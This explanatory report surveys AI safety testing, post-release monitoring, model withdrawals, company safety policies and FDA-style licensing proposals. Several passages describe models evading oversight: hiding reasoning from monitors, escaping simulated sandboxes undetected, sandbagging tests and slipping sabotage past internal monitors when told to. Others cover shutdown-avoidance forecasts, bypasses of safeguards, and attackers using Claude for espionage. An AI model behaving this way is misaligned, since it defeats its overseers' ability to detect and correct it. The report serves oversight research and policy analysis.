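With 100,000 requests that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance, the result is about 63 percent, though no single request looks dangerous.

Much of the risk usually comes from the few worst requests, and a larger service will receive worse ones than any in the test. Jones and colleagues found that the worst cases grow in a fairly regular way. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only 1 request in *n* reaches or exceeds. Then, for large *n*,

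−log *Q*(*n*) ≈ *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *C* and *k* are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten most dangerous requests in the test.

For example, suppose that 1 request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−4 (1 in 10,000), and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10^−3 (1 in 1,000). Making *n* ten times larger has reduced the exponent from 4 to 3, or to three-quarters of its size. If the pattern holds, the exponent is 2.25 for 1 request in 10,000, a probability of about 1 in 180, and about 1.69 for 1 request in 100,000, or roughly 1 in 50. A developer who had tested only 1,000 requests could therefore expect a much larger service to receive some that get past the model's refusals roughly 1 time in 50.

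Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, using requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, the estimated risk was within a factor of ten of the actual risk 86 percent of the time. For the single most dangerous request, the figure was 72 percent across all their settings. The method tended to overestimate the risk, underestimating it only 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model. It also gave useful forecasts of how often models would choose to seek power or avoid being switched off, but only in multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what a model does with real tools.

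A forecast that could be off by a factor of ten either way is rough but more informative than a count of zero. The larger doubt is how far the line continues. Jones and colleagues checked it over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, but going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. They expect the method to extend that far but lacked the resources to check. Their forecasts also depend on only ten requests, so one unusual request can shift the result.

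The method also assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution. This assumption fails if an attacker studies the model and adapts, or if a customer finds a new use for it. Jones and colleagues suggest also applying the method to live traffic, to estimate how long a release can continue at low risk. Those requests are real, but the method then becomes a form of monitoring.

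Williams and colleagues instead propose replaying more of the conversations most likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for that selection. Suppose that the fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations arises only when an agent lacks a permission it needs, and that 1 conversation in 1,000 meets this condition. The fault's rate within that group is 1 in 10,000, so 100,000 replays from the group should contain about 10 cases. A random sample would need 100 million replays to find as many. Dividing the group's rate by 1,000 gives the overall rate. But the researchers have to know which conversations are likely to go wrong, and they will miss any case that occurs outside the group they choose.

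### What old conversations leave out

A replay can test a model only in situations that users of earlier models have created. If a developer gives a model access to people's email for the first time, replaying old conversations can't test whether the model will leak or delete messages. People also use more capable models in new ways, as Anthropic found when its staff gave Claude Mythos Preview broader tasks than those in the old prompts Anthropic had replayed.

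Williams and colleagues accept that their results do not show that replay works when models' capabilities change suddenly. All four of their releases were versions of GPT-5, used in much the same way within eight months. World events, new products and the school year can also change what people ask.

A replay stops after one reply, so it misses how users react to the model. Someone who gets a flattering reply may confide more, and someone who is refused may rephrase the request. One reply is enough to catch flattery like that of the GPT-4o update, but not emotional dependence that develops slowly. The GPT-5.4 forecast for encouraging such dependence was too low by a factor of three.

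### When the reasoning no longer shows the fault

Several of the faults on OpenAI's list depend on what the model writes while it reasons. For instance, a response counts as presenting invented facts as true only if the model indicated in its reasoning that the information was false. If a later model stopped writing this down, the grader would find fewer cases even if the model deceived people just as often. The forecast and the rate measured after release would both fall, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

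Researchers now have evidence that AI systems' reasoning is becoming less visible. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on interviews with 25 experts to warn that some of the most useful ways to monitor AI could become less effective. A follow-up on 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), drew on the institute's tests of models before release. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than expected.

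According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best earlier model had reached problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often models do this without being told to.

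AISI also found weaknesses in monitors that watch a model's actions. It told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. These figures exclude refusals, and the model refused in 64 percent of its test runs. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, about 16 percent of all runs there ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off, and the test measured whether the model could escape when told to, not how often it would try on its own.

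OpenAI expects the trend to continue. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing the reasoning down. Later training on rewarded tasks, or on text written by other models, can give models more control over what they write. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how easily a model could evade a monitor. But companies want models that predict text well, and they use these kinds of later training to make models more capable, so they are unlikely to give up either just to keep the reasoning readable.

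### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has continued to publish results from replay. The GPT-5.6 system card forecast a small fall in unacceptable replies about mental health and gave figures that OpenAI could later check against real use. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

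According to the same overview, Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Flags could therefore have dropped because Astra misbehaves less, because it reveals less of its misbehaviour, or both. Astra was also less likely to break security and safety restrictions in other tests, which supports the first explanation. But when OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

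A forecast that Astra will receive half as many flags as Sol is also hard for outsiders to check, because they would need to know how many flags each model received in real use. The replayed tasks came from OpenAI's staff, who may use the model differently from its customers. OpenAI describes replay as a complement to other safety tests, not a replacement. When it released Astra, it also extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to all outside use in which the model works with tools, and said this required significant computing power.

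## After release: catching misuse and withdrawing a model

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it extended its monitoring for misbehaviour by the model. AI companies also watch for misuse by their customers, which tests before release can't find because customers aren't using the model yet. When a company finds serious misuse or a serious weakness, it can close accounts or withdraw the whole model, unless it has published the model's parameters.

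### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged suspicious activity in its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

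Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find a flaw, write an attack and gain initial access, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in December that the group had used Claude to do the work of a ten-person team, with one person in charge. Claude also made things up, including login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results before relying on them.

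According to Graham, Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first attack it could confirm. An automated system flagged it, and staff started investigating immediately. Over the next ten days, they worked out how far the campaign extended, banned accounts as they found them, warned affected organisations and passed information to the authorities. Anthropic also improved its hacking filters and shared technical traces of the campaign with other AI companies.

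Two weeks is quick compared with drug surveillance, which often takes years to reveal a problem. But Claude could complete a stage of an attack in hours, so the group had time for many attempts before anyone stopped it.

### What a test of the model could not have shown

Anthropic knew before September that Claude had some ability to hack. Graham's team had tracked that skill since late 2022, and in 2025 models began to beat people in some hacking competitions. Anthropic could see the capability before release but not the misuse, which began only when the group chose its targets and set Claude to work on them.

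A model's output can look the same whoever asks for it. Scanning a network for weaknesses is a routine service if the owner has ordered it but may be a crime otherwise, and the group relied mostly on standard tools that defenders also use. Testers can pose as a spy and see whether Claude refuses their requests, but they learn only how it responds to that script. Anthropic identified the real group partly from details that appear only in real use. The group's targets matched those of earlier Chinese operations, and its operators kept Chinese office hours, with breaks for lunch and national holidays.

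Drug trials have the same limitation. A trial of a painkiller can measure relief and side effects, but not how many pills will end up on the black market.

### Misuse cases from 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had disrupted two influence campaigns. One was a Russian campaign whose operators ran a fake research centre that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The centre recruited local people who apparently did honest research without knowing who employed them. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, and some of their false claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

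They also used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that these updates gave information about campaigns that investigators had not previously attributed to Russia. No test of ChatGPT could have produced that evidence, and governments might have struggled to get it by other means.

The Iranian campaign placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications under the names of seven invented journalists. The first article that OpenAI found appeared in July 2025 and the last in October 2026. The operators may not have used ChatGPT for the earliest articles, so OpenAI may have taken much less than fifteen months to notice the operators. Closing the accounts did not remove the articles.

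Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a fraud that could not be detected from any single conversation. A Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude wrote most of the personas' messages. A tester who read one chat would have seen a model playing a character, which many legitimate products ask it to do. To recognize the deception, the tester would also have needed to know what the company had told its customers.

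### What monitoring misses

Companies can count the misuse they catch, but they don't know how much they miss. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. If that number doubled next year, misuse might have doubled, or the company's detection might have improved. The FDA faces a similar problem with voluntary reports of side effects, though its database includes cases the manufacturer did not find.

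Each company also sees only how its own service is used. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the groups the company had banned were increasingly using several AI models. One company may therefore see a request for a video script, another may see the video, and neither may see where it ends up. Sharing information helps only after somebody has noticed a problem.

Banned users can also come back. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave researchers access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Some of the researchers had military links. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the platform's operator returned within days.

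In another case, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished system ran on the customer's own computers with a different AI model, so Anthropic's ban stopped Claude from helping with further development but could not switch the system off.

Even when staff can read everything, they may not be able to tell whether a user means harm. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considered adversarial and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Two other researchers were using Claude to study toxins that might lead to painkillers or to weapons, and the biology filter let most of their work through, as Anthropic had designed it to. The company concluded that it should offer its most advanced biology abilities only to users whose identity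 and purpose it has checked.

Safeguards may also push people towards weaker models. A researcher working on dangerous bird flu viruses used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because filters on the stronger models would have blocked the work. Anthropic found no hacking misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in the eight months it reviewed. It credits their safeguards, which is plausible, but Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three months, few organisations had access to Mythos, and Anthropic could count only the misuse it had detected.

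### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) supplies most of the dates below.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| The month before launch | Anthropic doubles the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards against hacking |
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on general release, and Mythos 5 goes to a few trusted partners |
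| 12 June | The US government orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government allows a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide with a new filter |

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m., according to a company statement quoted in Willison (2026). The order used export controls, which limit the technology that may go to foreigners, and it covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, though its other models stayed available.

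The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details, according to Anthropic. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. The model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) adds that Amazon's warning went to officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations.

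Anthropic disputed that this justified withdrawing the model. It tested several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that they could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration. Anthropic therefore argued that the researchers had got past the outer edge of its safeguards and reached only routine defensive work. It had set the filters to block many harmless requests so that someone who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

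Comparing Fable 5 with weaker models was sensible, because a bypass adds little danger if it unlocks only what those models can already do. But Anthropic ran the tests itself while its newest product was off the market. The tests covered the flaws in Amazon's report, but the same bypass method might have worked on harder ones. Anthropic says the method exposed none of the model's unique abilities.

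The new filter stops Amazon's method in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. If it stopped exactly 99 percent, and each attempt were independent, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting at least one past it. Anthropic says whatever gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. A hundred blocked requests from one account would also stand out, so the filter is more useful when staff monitor accounts too.

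Anthropic says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own test results are less likely to explain the suspension.

### The complaint that nobody published a standard

Two think tanks that disagree about regulation made similar criticisms. The libertarian Cato Institute, which opposes licensing AI models, complained that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Sexton, who wants mandatory checks before release, wrote for the centre-left Third Way that the government had explained neither its decision to lift the order nor what changes had made the model safe. Anthropic did describe its new filter, but other developers cannot learn from that description what the government requires.

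*U.S. Order Forces Anthropic to Suspend Fable 5, Mythos 5* (WinBuzzer, 2026) reports that Anthropic also objected to the government's reliance on verbal evidence. The government may have had information that it could not publish. Even so, other companies could learn little from the episode except that a released model could be withdrawn overnight. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

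The June order stopped a model, but the government didn't publish its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the government caught a real danger or raised a false alarm. The details Anthropic has published point to a false alarm, or at most a minor fault.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score methods of bypassing a model's safeguards on four things: how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work an attacker would still have to do, and how easily others could find them. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score low on adding to what existing tools can do. A shared scale would give companies and officials a specific basis for discussion, but they would still have to agree on the score at which a model should be withdrawn.

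### How the withdrawal compares with a drug recall

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after releasing it, on the day it received the order. Rofecoxib was on sale for about five years before Merck withdrew it. Part of the difference is technical, because Anthropic and its cloud partners control the computers that run Fable 5 and can cut off every user at once. A drug company has to reach wholesalers, pharmacies and patients, and people who miss the news may keep taking the pills they have at home.

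The other part is the standard of proof. Merck acted on the results of a placebo-controlled trial, while the US government acted on a report that Fable 5 might help attackers, without having to show that anyone had used it for an attack. A drug regulator could also act much faster if it withdrew medicines on reports of possible harm, but it would remove many useful ones.

Fable 5 also returned to the market quickly, after 19 days. Alosetron, the bowel drug that left the American market in November 2000, did not return until 2002, under tight restrictions on prescribing. Anthropic could train a filter and test it on thousands of requests in days, whereas a drug company may need new studies in patients to show that its drug is safe enough to return.

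Withdrawing an AI model is still an incomplete remedy. Anyone who used Fable 5 to find a software flaw on 10 June still knew about it after 12 June. The suspension was also broader than the order required. Pharmacists can refuse a drug to patients who shouldn't have it, but Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so American hospitals and businesses lost access too. The GPT-4o rollback was less disruptive because OpenAI could move users to an earlier version of the same model in about a day.

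### Training gpt-oss to be dangerous before releasing it

None of these remedies works for an open-weight model, so the tests before release have to cover what other people might turn it into.

OpenAI tried to do this in August 2025 with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers had usually tested how often the released version of such a model refused harmful requests. A test like that is little guide to what an attacker could do after training the refusals away. OpenAI therefore trained its own model to be more capable of harm and tested that version, which it did not release.

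The researchers used a nearly finished version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of millions of dollars who could not build a comparable model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. It soon refused almost nothing, and its general abilities stayed about the same. They then trained it further in biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and in hacking, with practice challenges.

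The comparison models were OpenAI's o3, a closed model, and three open-weight ones: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had rated o3 below its High threshold in both fields. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it averaged about the same as o3, and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It also scored below o3 on hacking.

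OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that even the trained versions did not reach High. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or came close to gpt-oss. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

This is a much better test for an open-weight model than counting refusals, though one of its flaws probably makes it overstate the little that gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. The researchers gave the rival open-weight models no harmful training, and that training would probably have raised their scores.

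Even with perfect measurements, comparing each new model with existing ones can miss a large gain in capability that builds up over several releases. If five developers in turn each release a model 3 points better than the best one available, each can say that its own release adds little, but attackers end up with a model 15 points better than the one they started with. For gpt-oss, OpenAI also checked whether the model reached a fixed threshold.

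The result also depends on the training methods and tools available in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues found that having several copies of the model vote on an answer did not help in biology, but someone may later find a technique that does. If OpenAI discovered in 2027 that a new method made gpt-oss dangerous, it could warn people but not withdraw the model.

### Official tests of open-weight models in 2026

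Government testers have examined leading open-weight models from China, usually after release. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, the month it was released, and published the results on 1 May. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out 22 days after the model's release. CAISI worked with the UK's AISI to examine Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

| Model | Release | Official results | Main finding |
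|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | 1 May | About 8 months behind the best models overall |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 8 July | Hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July, with parameters due by 27 July | Before the parameters came out | Took over a small simulated network in 1 of 10 attempts |

CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and found its safeguards mixed. Its overall ability matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so it was further behind in general than in hacking. A single figure for how far open models lag can therefore overstate their lag in hacking, the field that matters most for safety.

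The Kimi K3 test used a simulated network called The Last Ones. Kimi K3 completed an average of about 17 of the 32 steps, close to Opus 4.6's 16 and below Mythos Preview's 22. The most capable US models at the time averaged 28.5. If the conditions were comparable, Kimi K3 was about five months behind in this kind of hacking.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came at a better time than the other two assessments. Moonshot AI was already offering the model as an online service but had not yet published its parameters, so it could still have withheld them. According to TechInformed, the testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. Moonshot AI published the parameters anyway. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI had the power to prevent this, and the results served mainly to warn defenders.

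### Whether to publish the parameters

The Fable 5 suspension is a good argument for open release. A business that had built its products on Fable 5 lost the model in an evening because of a dispute it had no part in. If the business had run an open-weight model on its own computers, nobody could have switched the model off, and it could have kept its customers' data on site. Cost is another advantage. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on most of CAISI's benchmarks.

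Open release also gives safety researchers access that developers of closed models usually withhold. Researchers can examine the model's internal workings, train it further and repeat an experiment years later on the same parameters. They don't need the developer's permission to publish what they find.

The case against open release is that the developer can no longer monitor how the model is used. Graham told Congress that Anthropic could detect and disrupt the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers had to use its systems. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company would have had the logs, and the victims might have been the first to notice. Safeguards don't make up for this because further training can remove them, as OpenAI showed when it trained gpt-oss to refuse almost nothing. A developer also can't fix a weakness in copies that other people hold,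 whereas Anthropic could fix the one in Fable 5.

The benefits of release seem to outweigh the risks for a model like gpt-oss, which stayed below the danger threshold after a determined attempt to make it harmful. The case for releasing Kimi K3 is weaker because it can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network when given initial access, and many real organisations have weak defences. Attackers could already get similar abilities from closed models, but the companies running those models might notice the misuse.

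Withholding one model may only delay the danger, because another developer can publish a similar one a few months later. Even a delay can be useful. The Decoder reports that AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as time in which defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and fix flaws. Defenders had about four months between Opus 4.6 in February and GLM-5.2 in June.

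## Company policies and proposals to license AI models like drugs

Moonshot AI was free to publish Kimi K3's parameters regardless of what the official testers found. American developers usually have the same freedom, although the order on Fable 5 was an exception. Unlike a drug company, an AI company mostly decides for itself which tests a model must undergo, what counts as a bad result and what happens after one, and it can change those rules later.

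### What triggers a review and what a bad result stops

Three leading developers set out their rules in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind.

| Company | What triggers a review | Whether internal use counts | What a bad result must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The calendar (every three to six months), plus the release of a significantly more capable model | Yes, if the company decides that a model adds significant risk | Nothing automatically, except in some situations that depend on competitors |
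| OpenAI | A planned release, a major change in how people can use a model, or an unexpected jump in ability | Yes, for agents that substantially advance what AI can do | Release at the "High" level, and further development at "Critical", until safeguards are adequate |
| Google | The first outside release of a new frontier model, and later versions with important new abilities | Only high-risk internal use, and only for some dangers | Outside release and some internal use, until the company judges the risk acceptable |

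All three policies focus on extreme harm. OpenAI's covers harm that kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The sycophantic GPT-4o update was far less harmful than that, so the framework would not have stopped it. OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025, preferring to handle it through other rules. Google has a threshold for models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, but calls it exploratory.

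The companies have different rules for internal use. Once a model reaches the High level in hacking, OpenAI requires protections against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. Google doesn't require extra protections against misuse by its own staff, because it considers background checks and access limits sufficient, but it does review high-risk internal uses of models that might be able to evade oversight. Anthropic must at least cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. It is unclear whether any of these rules would have applied to the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was testing that model rather than using it for work.

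Company executives make the final decisions. At OpenAI, the leadership can reject an internal safety group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees both. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide. Each policy also lets the company take competitors into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival has released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, but it must say so publicly, stay more protective than the rival and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk. A drug company can't get the FDA to relax its requirements by pointing to a competitor's dangerous product.

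OpenAI has the strictest rule on paper. Its framework tells the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The framework doesn't specify those safeguards because, in 2025, OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. OpenAI had not yet done so in August 2026, when preliminary tests suggested that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that month, reports that the company paused reward-based training for two weeks that summer. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical, and OpenAI released it the same month with stronger safeguards.

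The rule probably contributed to the slowdown, although the Hugging Face attack was another reason. But OpenAI was working out the requirements for a Critical model while it had one waiting for release. This is like a drug company helping to write the approval criteria after seeing its own trial results.

OpenAI has since proposed an earlier gate. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those aviation and nuclear power companies prepare, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now. OpenAI has also begun letting outside groups assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names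 Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first of these groups. Such access makes it harder for a company to overlook bad evidence, but doesn't by itself give the assessors power to stop anything.

### Anthropic's move from thresholds to risk reports

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. It dropped that promise in version 3 of its policy, published on 24 February 2026, the same day its staff began using Claude Mythos Preview.

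The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep at least its level 3 protections for models that could help novices make biological weapons. It now only recommends that the industry protect models against theft by the most capable governments. A public "roadmap" lists safety goals that the company will grade itself on but does not treat as binding.

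The main addition is the risk report, in which Anthropic must explain how dangerous its models are with safeguards in place and why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. Outside review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. Since April, the trust that helps oversee the company has also been able to request one.

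"Highly capable" has a demanding definition. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. Suppose that computing power and more efficient methods each normally contribute a threefold improvement in a year, for a ninefold improvement overall. Doubling the speed would fit two years' progress into one:

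9 × 9 = 81

An 81-fold improvement in a year would therefore meet the second condition. Doubling researchers' output might not be enough, because progress does not always increase in proportion to work. In July, Anthropic clarified that the condition would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much. That was the fourth amendment to version 3 in less than five months. Frequent changes are reasonable when a company is still learning what to measure, but they leave outsiders with no fixed standard to hold it to.

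Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. In the first, it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs. The policy does not require a delay in a close race against a careless rival, where the pressure to cut corners would be greatest, though the company says it would still strongly consider one.

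Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had been more ambiguous than it expected. It could add safeguards as a precaution without knowing whether a model had crossed a threshold, as it did with Claude Opus 4, but this left it with only a weak case for asking other companies or governments to do the same. Governments had also moved more slowly than it had hoped, and some protections it might need later could be impossible for one company to provide. For example, the research organisation RAND considers the highest of its security levels for model parameters "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

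Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, though people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself.

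Chris Painter, policy director at METR, was more worried by what the change implied. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* quotes him saying that Anthropic "believes it needs to shift into triage mode" because methods for assessing risk are not keeping up with the models.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, is the most detailed outside analysis. They were initially rather negative. In their view, a pause would have been a believable signal that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, because it would have required a sacrifice. A report that admits to high risk while defending a release will not have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". They argued that if the problem is that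 no company can safely slow down alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

Williams and Freund became more positive about Anthropic's new policy after studying it more closely. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old policy already let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor did not match them. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive protections or a halt. They thought it was better to be honest about these limits than to retain a promise the company would not follow in practice.

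METR's public criticism of the August risk report supports part of their case, but it came out months after the period the report covered. Periodic reports work more like monitoring than a gate, because they can show that a company's reasoning was poor, but often only after staff or customers have had the model for months.

### What the licensing proposals would copy

If companies can't be expected to stop themselves, a government could stop them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told the US Congress in 2023 that it should create an FDA-like system to weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale AI releases. Several later proposals also use drug regulation as a model, but they would copy different parts of it.

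Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop wrote *Safe before sale* (2023) for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. They proposed copying the series of gates used in drug development. At each gate, developers would have to prove that their model was safe enough to continue. Regulators would examine the evidence directly, as the FDA does, and charge developers fees to pay for the work. Oversight would continue after release.

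In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, an American research group, put more weight on information. Because the FDA can refuse a drug, companies have to produce evidence that they would otherwise have little reason to collect or share. AI Now was also interested in the FDA's requirement that companies prove their products work. Most AI safety tests don't measure whether a product works, though many buyers would like to know.

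In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, also called for governments to license AI models as the FDA licenses drugs. This would copy the FDA's best-known power, keeping a product off the market until the agency approves it.

### How well the comparison holds up

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell, also at Harvard, examine whether AI models could be licensed like drugs. They call the FDA's method "approval regulation", in which the regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the product may go further. Many other rules do only half of this. For example, a law can make companies publish test results without letting anyone block a release, or limit who may enter a market without requiring new tests.

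Company testing and regulatory review strengthen each other. A company tests more thoroughly when it has to persuade a sceptical regulator, and the regulator can insist on good methods because it needs the results for its decision. A company that expects to seek approval for many future products also has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator.

To license AI models like drugs, a regulator has to know what product it is judging. A drug is a particular molecule, but customers can train an AI model further or connect it to new tools, and either may make it more dangerous. Requiring approval for every change would overwhelm the regulator, but requiring it only for large changes would let a developer make a large change in small steps without approval.

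Evidence is also harder to combine when it is unclear what counts as the product. The FDA can combine results from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. If an AI developer runs 3,000 tests on one model without a failure, the model's failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, by the rule of three. But if the developer splits those tests equally among ten versions that behave differently, each version gets only 300 tests, and the limit for each rises to 1 in 100.

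Models can also do harm before anyone sells them. A failed drug usually goes unused, but a thief who copies an unreleased model can use it at once. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether large training runs or data centres should need regulators' approval, long before a model's release. The attack on Hugging Face strengthens the case for an early gate.

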